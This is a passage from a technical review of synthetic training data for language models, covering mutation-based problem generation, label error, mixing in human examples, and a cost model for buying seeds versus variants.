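| All three operators, with the archive | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

Training only on seed problems with new numbers made the student worse, with or without the archive, so the gains depended on the language-model mutations. The gains were clear on problems close to the seeds, but on MATH-500 the gain of 1.6 points over the untrained model was well inside the margin of error of about 4 points.

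This may be partly because the compartments separate problems by setting, which is close to the kind of variety that helped least in Jung and colleagues' test. An archive with a compartment for each solution method would guard against narrowing more directly, but it would need a reliable way to identify the method.

Label error was high. GPT-5 mini judged 22% of problems invalid when the untrained student changed only settings, and 44% when it used all three operators. With the trained students, the figures were 36% and 37%. Röpke and colleagues expected learnability to screen out faulty problems, since a student should always fail a problem whose reference answer is wrong. This worked for the untrained model, but for the trained models, problems with high learnability scores were more likely to be invalid. As the student improves, sound problems become too easy, so a growing share of the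 problems it gets "right" only some of the time are faulty.

Problems can easily be ambiguous, as one of the published examples shows. A bank of fog crosses a city 72 miles wide, starting at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slowing "uniformly" to half that speed. The label gives the crossing time as 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls steadily over time, but the answer is about 399 minutes if it falls steadily over distance.

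The mutations also take computing power. Average use of the processors that generate text rose from 3% in ordinary training to 52% with all three operators. The runs with mutation were consistently slower, even though these processors had been mostly idle.

### Mutating towards a measured target

In some fields, a program can measure the property that the seeds lack, so the operator can try to generate examples that have it. Abi-Karam, Zhou and Hao (2026) did this in *SyntheticHLS* for high-level synthesis, which turns C or C++ code into a circuit design. They wanted to train a model that predicts a circuit's speed and size from its code. The synthesis software computes the labels, so widening the set adds little label error.

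A language model first wrote 68 working seed designs, most of them small and simple. Each went through nine rounds of mutation. In every round, the model received the design, a report on its structure, and one target, such as more functions, deeper chains of function calls, or a wider range of trade-offs between speed and size. It wrote eight candidates, and the best one that compiled and passed its checks became the next parent. Roughly 30 to 80% of candidates were valid, depending on the round and subject, and almost every design had at least one valid candidate in each round.

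The 68 final designs were much more spread out than the seeds. On a plot that combined nine measurements, the seeds lay roughly along a line, while the final designs filled a broad area. Some of that spread was expected, because the method targeted three of the nine measurements. As independent evidence, a model trained on the final designs predicted the seed designs better than a model trained on the seeds predicted the final ones. On standard benchmark designs, however, the two models did about equally well, though the one trained on the final designs was slightly better at predicting speed.

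Generating both sets took about 24 hours. Nine rounds of eight candidates take 72 model calls per seed, not counting repairs, and the same calls could have produced 72 fresh designs. Abi-Karam and colleagues argue that fresh designs would probably stay within the model's usual range, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that mutation can move designs beyond their seeds, but not whether another method could do so with fewer model calls.

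### Adding human data

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured the effect of replacing human examples with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions against a supplied text. They had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic example for each text, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, all of the same total size. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm to performance, but replacing the rest made it drop sharply.

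A closer test compared purely synthetic training sets with sets that were 97.5% synthetic. Most sets had 5,000 examples, of which 125 were human-written in the mixed version. Including the human examples improved performance on every dataset. On the four question-answering datasets, BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with the reference answer, rose by 1.8 to 27 points across 12 pairs of runs. A second measure, meant to capture similarity of meaning, fell in three of the 12 pairs.

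Part of the benefit may come from style. The synthetic answers tended to be longer than human ones, and the test answers were human-written, so a few human examples could teach the student to be brief. Human input also went beyond the 125 examples. The prompt for every synthetic example included three human examples drawn at random from the full training set, so even the "purely synthetic" sets drew on a broad collection of human seeds.

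Ashok and May then estimated how many extra synthetic examples would give the same gain as 200 human ones. The last column shows their median estimate divided by 200.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (median) | Synthetic examples per human one |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia topics) | 236 | 1.2 |
| ROPES (reasoning about cause and effect) | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI (logical inference) | 16,905 | 85 |
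| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 36,901 | 185 |

On WANLI, buying a human example is better value if it costs less than about 85 synthetic ones. The estimates come from extending a fitted logarithmic curve, in some cases far beyond the data, so the larger figures are very rough. On FEVER, the student needed few extra examples because it was already close to the best score it could reach.

Mixtures also did better in later work on pretraining. Niklaus and colleagues compared training on rewritten web pages alone with training on an equal mixture of rewritten and original pages. Models trained on the mixture scored higher for all four rewriting formats, by 1.1 to 2.0 points for three of them and by an insignificant 0.1 for mathematics problems. Most of the gain came from tests of everyday language and common sense. When they varied the proportions, scores peaked with 60 to 80% synthetic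 text.

The quality of the original text also matters. Rewritten low-quality pages scored 9.6 when mixed with low-quality originals and 13.0 when mixed with high-quality ones. Web pages are plentiful, but a developer with 165 seeds has no similar supply of originals to add.

Human writers can also fill gaps that no measure of variety would detect. The first KinyaMed corpus started from English concepts and machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker who read it found the sentences grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. Bayizere discarded the corpus and used phrases written directly in Kinyarwanda.

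### Whether to buy a seed or a variant

Suppose a seed costs c and a usable variant costs v, including the cost of variants that a filter rejects. A developer who makes m usable variants of each of n seeds spends n(c + mv).

According to the coverage curve, the student's score falls short of the ceiling set by its seeds by V = A·m^(−α). Adding seeds raises that ceiling. If rare features are spread across seeds as they are across variants, the ceiling falls short of the best possible score by U = B·n^(−β). This second curve is an assumption, though it follows from the same reasoning as the first.

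One more seed, with its m variants, raises the score by about βU/n and costs c + mv. One more variant of every seed raises it by about αV/m and costs nv. Dividing each gain by its cost and cancelling n gives the rule. The next pound should buy a seed when

βU / (c + mv) > αV / (mv).

For example, suppose a seed costs £5 and a variant costs 5p, there are 100 seeds, A = 12, B = 60, and both exponents are 0.5. Then U is 6 points.

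| Variants per seed | V (points) | Gain per £10 spent on seeds | Gain per £10 spent on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.058 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 0.052 | 0.19 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.030 | 0.012 |

Money is better spent on variants than on new seeds until each seed has about 44 variants, at a total cost of £720. After that, another £720 would add 0.9 points if spent on variants, or 1.8 if spent on 100 new seeds with 44 variants each. If seeds cost £50 instead of £5, new seeds would become the better purchase at about 177 variants per seed, so a tenfold rise in seed price only quadruples the threshold.

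A developer can estimate the two curves by training students on one, two, four and eight variants per seed, then on a quarter, half and all of the seeds, and testing them on problems from other seeds. The curves may not have the assumed shape. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) fitted an S-shaped formula to 492 learning curves for small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Near its ceiling, this formula also follows a power law. But 68 of the curves were flat, mostly because the classifier never did better than guessing, and a flat curve can't be used to estimate when returns diminish.

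The effective sample size gives a simpler rule, which needs only the correlation r between variants of the same seed. The number of variants per seed that buys the most effective examples per pound is

m = √[(c/v) · (1 − r)/r].

At the prices above, this is 30 variants if r is 0.1 and 10 if r is 0.5. If a command-line task costs $500 to write and a variant costs $0.05, the figure from Li and colleagues, the numbers rise to 300 and 100.

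Those figures leave out the cost of training, which is the same for a variant as for a new seed. The company Mechanize estimates that cost at $2,400 per task for reinforcement learning. If training costs that much, each seed costs $1,000, and r is 0.1, the best number of variants per seed falls to about two.
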